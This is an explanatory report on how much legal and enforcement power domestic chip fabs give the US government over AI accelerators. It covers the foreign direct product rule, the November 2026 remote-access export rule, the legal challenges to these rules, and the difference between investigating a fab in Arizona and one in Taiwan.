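# What domestic chip fabs add to government control of AI computing power

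## Who makes an AI chip, and how does a state gain legal power over it?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor with circuits suited to the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Companies install tens of thousands of them in data centres, and a company without enough of them cannot train the largest models. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. Its main tool so far has been export controls. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, has required licences for shipping the most capable accelerators to China. The American rules apply even though most of those chips are made in Taiwan.

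The United States has subsidised chip factories, known as fabs, at home. Supporters mostly argue that domestic fabs protect the chip supply, because a war or blockade around Taiwan would cut the world off from its best chips. But a fab in Phoenix could make the American supply much safer while giving the US government hardly any new power over who buys the chips. How much power it adds depends on who carries out each step from chip design to finished server, and in which country.

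### Why chips are the usual point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through chips. It identifies four properties that make chips easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and trained models. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas anyone can copy a file. They are quantifiable, so a regulator can count them and add up their computing power. Finally, a handful of companies dominate several key steps of their production. A government can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems get built and by whom, and act against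 those who break its rules.

Only some of these properties bear on where a fab is located. Detectability concerns data centres, and moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona doesn't make any data centre easier to detect. Concentration matters most here. It leaves a regulator with few companies to deal with, but those companies are spread across several countries, so no state has all of them on its territory.

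### From design file to server

Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, is an accelerator that went on sale in 2024. Nvidia designs and sells the chip but owns no fab. Its engineers in California lay out the circuits with design software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. They then send the finished design, a very large file, off for manufacture. This step is called tape-out, and most of the work after it happens in Asia.

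The file goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of the foundries, which are companies that run fabs to make chips for customers. TSMC turns the file into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. It makes most of its advanced masks itself, in Taiwan. The next step, wafer fabrication, takes several months. The fab uses the masks to print and etch the layers onto a disc of silicon (the wafer) until it holds dozens of copies of the chip, called dies.

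The machines in the fab come from few suppliers. A process of 5 nanometres or below requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, as OECD's *The chip landscape* explains, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. (A smaller number of nanometres means a newer process with denser circuits, but the number is no longer a physical measurement.) Much of the etching, deposition and inspection equipment comes from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at the most advanced processes, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026*.

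Before the wafer leaves for packaging, needle-like probes test each die to find the faulty ones. The share that works is called the yield. Advanced packaging then joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. A Blackwell processor has two large dies and up to eight memory stacks. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company that makes much of its memory in Asia. TSMC does most of this packaging, mainly in Taiwan. Among independent packaging companies, Taiwanese and Chinese firms hold more than 70% of the market, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. After a final test, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the processors on boards and build the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly the United States.

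### Territory, nationality and item

A state can claim legal power over a step in this chain on three grounds.

Territory is the oldest and broadest basis for legal power. A state may regulate what anyone does within its borders, including through labour law, tax, inspection, court orders and seizure. A Taiwanese company that etches wafers in Phoenix is subject to American law there, just as an American company is.

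A state can regulate people and companies based on their nationality, even when they work abroad. When BIS tightened its rules in October 2022, it also required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and American engineers soon began to leave Chinese chip companies. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone physically in the country, so it includes TSMC's Arizona subsidiary but not its parent company in Hsinchu.

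The third ground is the item itself. American export law applies to goods of US origin wherever they are, and through the foreign direct product rule it also applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools. This is how BIS can restrict a die that a Taiwanese company made in Taiwan and that has never been in the United States. This power covers only listed products, destinations, uses and buyers, not the rest of the foreign factory's business.

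The table shows which grounds give Washington power over each step in the usual case, with the wafers coming from Taiwan.

| Step | Usual companies | Usual place | American grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States | Territory, nationality, item |
| Masks | TSMC | Taiwan | Item |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Item |
| Wafer test | TSMC, Taiwanese test houses | Taiwan | Item |
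| Stacked memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Item; nationality for Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Item |
| Final test | Taiwanese test houses | Taiwan | Item |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Item; territory for plants in the US |

Moving wafer fabrication to Arizona adds territory to the fabrication row as a basis for US legal power, along with nationality for the subsidiary that runs the fab. It doesn't change the design row, which already gives Washington a lot of power because the designer decides what the chip can do and usually who may buy it. Much of TSMC's business starts with American companies. North American customers accounted for 70% of its revenue in 2024, according to BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US*.

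Chip companies and their suppliers often make their goods outside the countries where they are headquartered. US-headquartered companies made 53.4% of the world's chip sales in 2025, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*. Fabs in the United States had about 6% of the world's foundry capacity, according to late 2023 estimates from the research firm TrendForce, cited in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. Sales and foundry capacity are different measures, and the second excludes factories that make only their owner's chips, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. Suppliers show a similar pattern. Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, report an October study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. It found that US chipmakers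 buy 95% of their equipment and materials from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan, but only 68% of those goods come from factories in the same three regions. A fab in Arizona therefore still depends on goods over which other governments have territorial power.

Territory may still add something even though the item ground already covers every row of the table, because international law has long distinguished making a rule from enforcing it. States often make rules about conduct abroad, but in the *Lotus* case of 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. BIS can forbid a sale by TSMC in Taiwan and punish the company afterwards through fines, its American assets or its access to American tools. But American officials can't enter the Hsinchu fab with a warrant.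 They depend on what the company tells them, what Taiwan's government allows, and how much the company fears losing its American suppliers and customers.

### What the United States can make in late 2026

Territorial power over a fab is worth only as much as the fab produces, and for AI chips the American total is still small.

TSMC is furthest along. Its first Arizona fab runs a 4-nanometre process and, in July 2026, was increasing output and contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Apple and Nvidia are among its customers, according to *Course à l'IA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from the site in October 2025. TSMC does not separately report the fab's monthly output, but it planned for 20,000 wafers a month when it announced the project in May 2020.

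The next two Arizona fabs will use newer processes. TSMC has finished the building for a 3-nanometre fab, as ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline* confirms from the company's earnings call. Chen says equipment installation will start in the fourth quarter of 2026. High-volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). A 2-nanometre fab should get its first equipment in September 2027. AI customers are moving to 3- and 2-nanometre processes, as TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) notes, but until the second half of 2027 TSMC can make AI dies in Arizona only on an older process that its largest customers are starting to leave.

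TSMC's further expansion in Arizona is only planned. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* reports that in July the company raised its commitment there to $265 billion, enough for perhaps ten fabs and two packaging plants, but gave no construction timetable and said the pace would depend on demand. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that even the finished site would hold only about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below.

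Intel's 18A is the most advanced process in volume production in the United States. Intel rates it as equal to or slightly ahead of other companies' 2-nanometre processes, and runs it at Fab 52 in Arizona and at Hillsboro, Oregon. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* puts the two sites' combined output at about 30,000 wafers a month, citing a July note from the investment research firm BlueFin rather than Intel itself. The wafers carry Intel's own Panther Lake laptop processors and, at Fab 52, its Clearwater Forest server processors. Neither is an AI accelerator of the kind that export controls target. TechSpot judged the output sufficient for Intel's own needs in July, but Hardwareluxx's *Ausbau der Kapazität* (2026), written late in the year, reports that Intel could meet only about half of demand across several of its processes. On either account,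 Intel has little capacity to spare for making other companies' chips.

Outside customers would make Intel matter for AI chips, since the big accelerator designers own no fabs. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the 18A family's first outside customer on 18 November 2026 without naming it. The customer will use a variant, 18A-P, which is only in early trial production. Intel is also fitting out another Arizona fab, Fab 62. Mass production there should begin by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, which also reports that Intel is investing in mask-making in the United States.

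Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is the newest of the group and the least proven. It uses a 2-nanometre process. *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware) gives a goal of about 50,000 wafers a month, with mass production in 2027. The main customer is Tesla. Samsung completed its version of Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving systems in July (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*), and its successor, AI6, should follow in late 2027. *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (CNews, 2026) reported that trial output was planned for late September or early October. Reports of Samsung's 2-nanometre yield range from 55% in Tom's Hardware to around 80% in CNews, but neither figure can describe volume production at Taylor, which hasn't started. As of 20 October, Samsung still had to demonstrate competitive yields and stable output there,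 according to Liang (2026) in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*.

On this evidence, one fab in the United States, owned by a Taiwanese company, was mass-producing dies for data-centre AI accelerators in late 2026.

### The American share of world output

Published estimates of each country's share of advanced chip production vary widely, mostly because analysts define "advanced" differently. For chips below 10 nanometres, Taiwan had 69% of production in 2022, South Korea had 31% and the United States had none, according to a study involving the Boston Consulting Group, as reported by TrendForce. For chips at 16 nanometres and below, van Gerven puts the US share at 12% in late 2023, with 17% expected in 2027.

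The OECD's data, from September 2025, are more recent but even looser, because they count all capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 20 nanometres. Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million, all measured in 8-inch equivalents. The American figure is 30% of the three combined. The American share of the world total must be lower, since South Korea, Japan and others also have such fabs.

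Even that figure overstates the American position in AI chips. Measured in the 12-inch wafers that modern fabs use, 0.84 million is roughly 370,000 a month. Intel's 18A output is about a twelfth of this, or about a seventh with the 20,000 wafers that TSMC planned for its first Arizona fab. Much of the rest is older capacity that no designer would choose for a new accelerator. For comparison, TechNode expects TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity alone to reach 100,000 wafers a month. The companies don't publish the fab-by-fab figures needed to calculate the precise American share of leading-edge output in late 2026, but it is clearly well below the OECD ceiling.

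Two forecasts give the United States about 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, but they use different dates and definitions. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* includes a projection of 28% of logic capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032. SemiMedia, a trade publication, cites a TrendForce estimate of about 28% of advanced capacity by 2030. Both forecasts depend on fabs that companies have yet to finish, and the association lobbies for the subsidies that help pay for them. If the forecasts are right, nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced capacity will still be outside the United States.

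### The test of added reach

This report uses "added reach" to mean the power a state has because a fab is on its soil, and would lack if a foreign fab made the same chip subject to the foreign direct product rule. The power to stop a shipment of accelerators from Arizona to a Chinese buyer is not added reach, because BIS could stop the same shipment from Taiwan.

The comparison has to keep the chip and its designer the same and change only where the chip is made. Any power Washington gets through Nvidia's presence in California, such as ordering Nvidia to refuse a customer, exists wherever the chip is made, so a domestic fab doesn't add it. A warrant to search the fab's own servers is a better candidate, because in Taiwan American officials would need the consent of Taiwan's government. Even a power that a domestic fab does add can be of little practical use if no statute yet authorises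 it or if the fab makes few AI chips.

The legal reach that a domestic fab adds can change without anyone moving a fab. The foreign direct product rule works only while foreign factories depend on American technology, and companies do redesign their supply chains to escape such dependence. Observer cites an October report that TSMC is exploring equipment with fewer rare-earth components, to limit the damage from possible Chinese export restrictions. Companies could also move away from American tools, though slowly and at great cost. The United States would still have territorial power over a fab in Phoenix, so that power could add a good deal later even if it adds nothing today.

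How much legal power a domestic fab adds also depends on the country. The United States is unusual in how far its export rules extend into other countries' factories. Most governments rely much more on controls at their own borders, so if the fab had been built abroad, they might have had no legal power over its chips. The same fab can therefore add more to Japan's power over AI chips than to that of the United States.

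## How far does the foreign direct product rule reach without a domestic fab?

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) puts certain foreign-made goods under the U.S. Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It is a set of rules, each written for a different class of goods or buyers. The version for AI chips is at 15 CFR 734.9(h).

A chip that meets the tests in that paragraph is "subject to the EAR", but that doesn't make selling it illegal. Other parts of the code set out which shipments need a licence. A chip made in Arizona is automatically subject to the EAR as a good of US origin, and it comes under the same licence requirements as a chip made in Hsinchu that meets the tests.

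### Three tests for a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell processor, shows how the tests work.

Under the product test, the chip has to be on BIS's control list because of its computing power. The main entry, 3A090, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

If a chip supports several number lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000. The strictest part of the entry starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The B200 is far above these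 limits.

BIS introduced the density figure in October 2023, replacing a limit on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia had stayed under that limit by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but much the same processing power. The density figure also stops a buyer from getting the same total processing power out of many smaller chips.

The technology or plant test requires a connection to American technology, which can take two forms. The chip may be the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as the design tools from Synopsys and Cadence. Or the fab, or a "major component" of it, may itself be the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, and the rule sets no minimum share of American content. A single deposition machine from Applied Materials can therefore bring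 a TSMC production line within the rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that equipment designed in the United States is enough, even if it was built elsewhere.

BIS's October 2023 version of the destination or end-use test is met when the seller knows that the chip is going to a country in one of three groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions), or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a seller can't avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs.

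A B200 shipped from Taiwan to Alibaba in Hangzhou meets every test, as does one shipped to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Under the 2023 wording, a B200 sold to a Japanese company for its own use in Osaka fails the destination test, so paragraph (h) doesn't apply.

### From Cold War goods to AI chips

The United States adopted the first direct product rule in 1959 to keep goods made abroad with sensitive American technology away from its Cold War adversaries. For sixty years the rule covered a narrow range of military goods and satellites and caused little controversy.

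That changed in 2020, when the first Trump administration used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip design company. BIS dropped the product test for Huawei, so any foreign-made chip came under the EAR if it was made with listed American software or equipment and Huawei was a party to the sale. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer, that September. This is the clearest evidence of what the FDPR can do without a domestic fab, because the US government ended those sales when TSMC had no advanced fab in the United States.

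BIS added a version of the rule for AI chips in October 2022, along with new controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it extended the licence requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. In December 2024 it added two more direct product rules for chipmaking equipment made abroad.

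The FDPR reached furthest under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power many of them could import. It also removed the FDPR's geographical limit for AI chips, so that all covered chips would be subject to the EAR wherever they went, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Sellers still needed a licence to supply companies anywhere in the world with Chinese headquarters or parents, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

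### The rule of November 2026

The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also introduced two large new controls and made it harder for foundries and packaging houses to ship advanced chips for designers that the bureau hasn't cleared.

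One of the new controls concerns rented computing power. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and new data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

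A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips or 330 B200s. This is a low limit, since developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one pool of computing power across several sites. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

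The control continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies a year later, its owner or operator needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS decides applications case by case, and it exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

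Suppliers have to do much of the checking. They must find out whether a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The other new control requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high in these countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report monthly, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but chips going there had already needed a licence since 2023.

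These requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR, so BIS still relies on the FDPR to control a chip made in Taiwan and sold to Malaysia. BIS clearly intends to cover such chips, since the new rule includes foreign foundries among the companies that must check their customers.

The table compares a B200 made in Taiwan with the same processor made entirely in Arizona.

| Buyer | Made in Taiwan | Made in Arizona |
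|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia | Licence needed since November 2026 | Licence needed since November 2026 |
| Data centre in Japan providing over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence needed since November 2026 | Licence needed since November 2026 |
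| Data centre in Japan without such customers | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| American AI company, for use in Texas | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The place of manufacture makes no difference in any of these cases, so a domestic fab does not extend BIS's power to decide which foreign buyers need a licence.

For some older chips, the place of shipment does matter. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider licences case by case for exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia can have the H200 made in Taiwan, bring it into the United States and export it from there. The government can therefore get such chips onto American territory, where its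 officials can inspect them, without a domestic fab.

### Sales inside the United States

Export law covers three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. If Nvidia sells 50,000 processors to an American AI company for a data centre in Texas, the sale is none of these, so BIS can't use the FDPR to refuse it, limit its size or attach conditions. BIS can act if the seller knows that the buyer plans to smuggle the chips abroad, because that would be an export.

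Export controls can keep chips from a Chinese competitor, but they can't slow down an American developer or make it report how many chips it has. This is a large gap for compute governance, because many of the companies that train the most capable models are American and do much of their training in the United States.

The gap also affects the new controls on rented computing power. A licence requirement that depends on an export, reexport or foreign transfer can't apply to chips that went from Phoenix to a data centre in Virginia and stayed there, even if a Chinese company rents them. The November rule covers foreign data centres, so a Chinese customer of an American one appears to fall outside it.

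A domestic fab wouldn't bring domestic sales under export controls. Delivering a chip from Phoenix to Texas isn't an export, and neither is importing one from Taiwan. The government would need another statute to control domestic sales. Congress could apply it to Nvidia, the buyer or the data centre, which are all already in the United States wherever the chip was made.

### American technology and foreign help

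Chipmakers today can hardly avoid the connection to American technology that the FDPR requires. Even Chinese fabs use machines they bought from American companies before the controls tightened. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips, in any country, risked violating the EAR. The warning followed from the rule, since the chips were probably the product of American software or equipment. But the rule's legal reach far exceeded the government's power to enforce it, because BIS had no practical way to stop Huawei from selling the chips in China.

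Enforcement works best against companies that have something to lose in the United States. In 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, which had sold Huawei disk drives made in Asia with equipment covered by the rule. Seagate has its main offices in California and couldn't give up the American market. TSMC is in a similar position. A small trading company in Kuala Lumpur that resells a few hundred servers may have no American business to lose, and it can close down before BIS identifies it.

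For such companies, BIS depends on other governments and needs their consent even to count the chips in a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department implicitly acknowledges this in the November rule, where it says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These threats may persuade Malaysia or Thailand to cooperate, but they may also lead some governments to forbid their companies from complying with American rules.

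A domestic fab does little to prevent smuggling. Smugglers usually get finished processors and servers after a lawful first sale, and a processor made in Arizona is as easy to resell in Kuala Lumpur as one made in Taiwan.

### The dispute over the rule's legality

International law generally accepts territory, nationality and substantial effects at home as grounds for regulating conduct. A sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one doesn't fit easily under any of these. The United States relies instead on the protective principle, which allows a state to regulate foreigners abroad when their conduct threatens its security or a few other basic interests. Classic examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. Trade agreements contain similar exceptions for essential security interests.

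Critics of the FDPR accept the principle but argue that BIS has stretched it too far. They object mainly to the rules tied to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties. These rules have no product test, so they can cover a games console or an old laptop that BIS lets anyone else buy freely. In 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It soon suspended this extension for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a deal in which China relaxed its controls on rare earths. To the critics, this suggests that the measure was a bargaining tool. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that states may largely define their own security interests but must do so in good faith.

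The argument is much weaker against the version for AI chips, which has a product test with published performance limits and covers goods with obvious military and intelligence uses. In the November rule, BIS says that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, defended the rule on similar grounds in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). An international court that was ready to reject the ban on laptops could still uphold the controls on AI chips. But the January 2026 policy complicates the American case. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main licensing threshold, and if BIS is willing to let China have it, the government will find it harder to argue that controlling much weaker chips is essential.

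The objection under domestic law concerns the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Critics take these words to mean that Congress accepted the existing limits of American jurisdiction and didn't invite BIS to extend them. They add that, under a doctrine from 1804, American courts interpret ambiguous statutes to avoid conflict with international law. The act also calls for limited use of unilateral controls. But it expressly refers to reexports and foreign persons, so Congress expected BIS to regulate some conduct abroad.

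The control on rented computing power has its own weakness. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under the existing act. BIS presents the rule as an extension of existing controls, and claims that since 2023 its rules have covered some cases in which a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips. A data centre operator challenging the rule would probably start with BIS's earlier advice.

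Few lawyers expect challenges to the FDPR to succeed, mainly because there is hardly anywhere to bring one. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there. At the WTO, the losing side can stop a case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had no members for years because the United States has blocked appointments. In American courts, foreign governments can't sue over customary international law without the US government's consent, and companies can't sue under the WTO agreements.

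Companies have a little more room to challenge the rule under domestic law, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court read those powers broadly when it refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's Entity List designation. Nvidia and TSMC, which have the most money at stake, also have good reasons not to sue. They constantly need licences and guidance from BIS, and defeating one rule might not be worth years of poor relations with the agency.

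If a court struck down the FDPR for AI chips, the place of manufacture would begin to matter. The US government would lose its main legal ground for controlling sales from Taiwan to China, except where it could act through Nvidia or another American company. Dies made in Arizona would still be of US origin, so BIS could control their export without the FDPR.

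## What can officials do at a domestic fab that they cannot do at a foreign one?

BIS applies almost the same export rules to a chip from Phoenix as to one from Hsinchu, but its agents have very different powers in the two cities. Suppose they suspect that a foundry's new customer is a front for a Chinese chip designer. They need access to the customer's files and the people who handled the order to prove it, and they can stop the sale only if they reach the wafers before they leave the fab.

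### At a fab in Arizona

Most of the agents' powers come from 50 U.S.C. 4820, the enforcement section of the Export Control Reform Act. They can demand books and records from anyone subject to the act and subpoena documents and witnesses. If TSMC's Arizona subsidiary refused, a federal district court could order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. An employee who claims the privilege against self-incrimination must still testify, but prosecutors then can't use the testimony against that employee.

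A subpoena also gives the company warning, and someone there may destroy the files before the deadline. Agents who fear this can ask a judge for a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the fab holds evidence of a crime. If the judge grants it, they can arrive unannounced and copy the servers. The act authorises inspections too, but the Constitution limits them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objects. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but chipmaking isn't one of them.

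Agents can also search, detain and seize goods subject to export controls, so they could hold a batch of suspect wafers at the loading dock while they investigate. To keep the wafers permanently, the government would need to use civil forfeiture, which the owner can fight in court.

Finally, the agents can make arrests. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Penalties* makes it unlawful to commit a violation, cause one or conspire in one. A manager in Phoenix who wilfully helped disguise the customer's identity could face up to 20 years in prison.

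Agents can use these powers only to enforce export controls. When a company resists an agency's subpoena, American courts ask, under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority and whether the information is reasonably relevant to that inquiry. A subpoena about a suspected Chinese front company would pass easily, but a subpoena for the number of chips an American AI company had bought for a data centre in Texas would probably fail unless BIS had some reason to suspect an export.

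### At a fab in Taiwan

American law does impose duties on companies abroad. The Export Control Reform Act lets officials collect information from both American and foreign persons. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that foreign companies that receive items subject to the EAR must show BIS their records on request. But the act allows investigations outside the United States only if they are "consistent with applicable law", which for a fab in Hsinchu includes Taiwanese law.

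BIS's usual tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to a foreign company by an export control officer from an American embassy or consulate. The check can take place before BIS decides on a license application (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification, which may concern goods that needed no license). The embassy, or in some countries the host government, writes to the company, names the transactions and asks for an appointment, so the company knows the date and can prepare. The officer then meets the managers, looks through invoices, air waybills and customs declarations, and asks to see the goods. TSMC's American machines are subject to the EAR, so BIS could ask to check them in this way.

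If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List without evidence of a violation. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for exports to that company. If the host government blocked the check and the check is still incomplete 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List. A government that refuses consent may therefore expose its own companies to these restrictions. Most of the companies affected so far have been in China, according to Diaz Trade Law.

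Few officers do this work. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Mondaq's *More Guards No Guides* identifies the 25 as export control officers. BIS had 12 a year earlier, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Its website lists only 11 postings, one of them in Taipei, but the list may predate the increase. The sponsors of a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) say that officers often cover several countries each and that dozens of countries have none.

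Under a 2002 legal assistance agreement, American prosecutors can ask Taiwan's authorities to collect evidence for a criminal case. Taiwanese officials carry out the request under their own law and at their own pace. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so a suspect who stays there is safe from an American arrest warrant.

An American court can sometimes order a foreign company to produce documents it keeps abroad. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld a fine of $50,000 a day against Marc Rich, a Swiss commodity trading company that had refused to give its records to a grand jury. The Swiss government then seized documents to stop the company from handing them over. TSMC has too much American business to ignore such an order, but Taiwan's government could step in as Switzerland's did.

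### Pressure from a distance

Washington can still put heavy pressure on a foreign foundry. In 2020 it made TSMC drop Huawei without sending agents into a fab. After the rule of November 2026, Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers and waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens foreign companies that take part in evasion with temporary export bans and a place on the Entity List. A listed foundry would soon have trouble getting spare parts and service for its American machines, a risk few foundries could accept to keep one customer.

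BIS can also fine companies for what they do abroad, though often long afterward. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes two cases involving SMIC, a Chinese foundry on the Entity List. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters through South Korea to SMIC. These machines add small amounts of other elements to silicon. The last alleged violation was in June 2022, more than three and a half years before the settlement. In the other case, the Shanghai subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, had a part in transferring over 800 controlled items to SMIC within China. Exyte reported the violations itself and paid $1.5 million. Without its report, BIS might have struggled to discover a transfer between two companies in China.

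The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, also moved slowly. According to a New York Times account cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected chip smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Even if the listing stops new supplies, it doesn't recover chips that have already gone to China.

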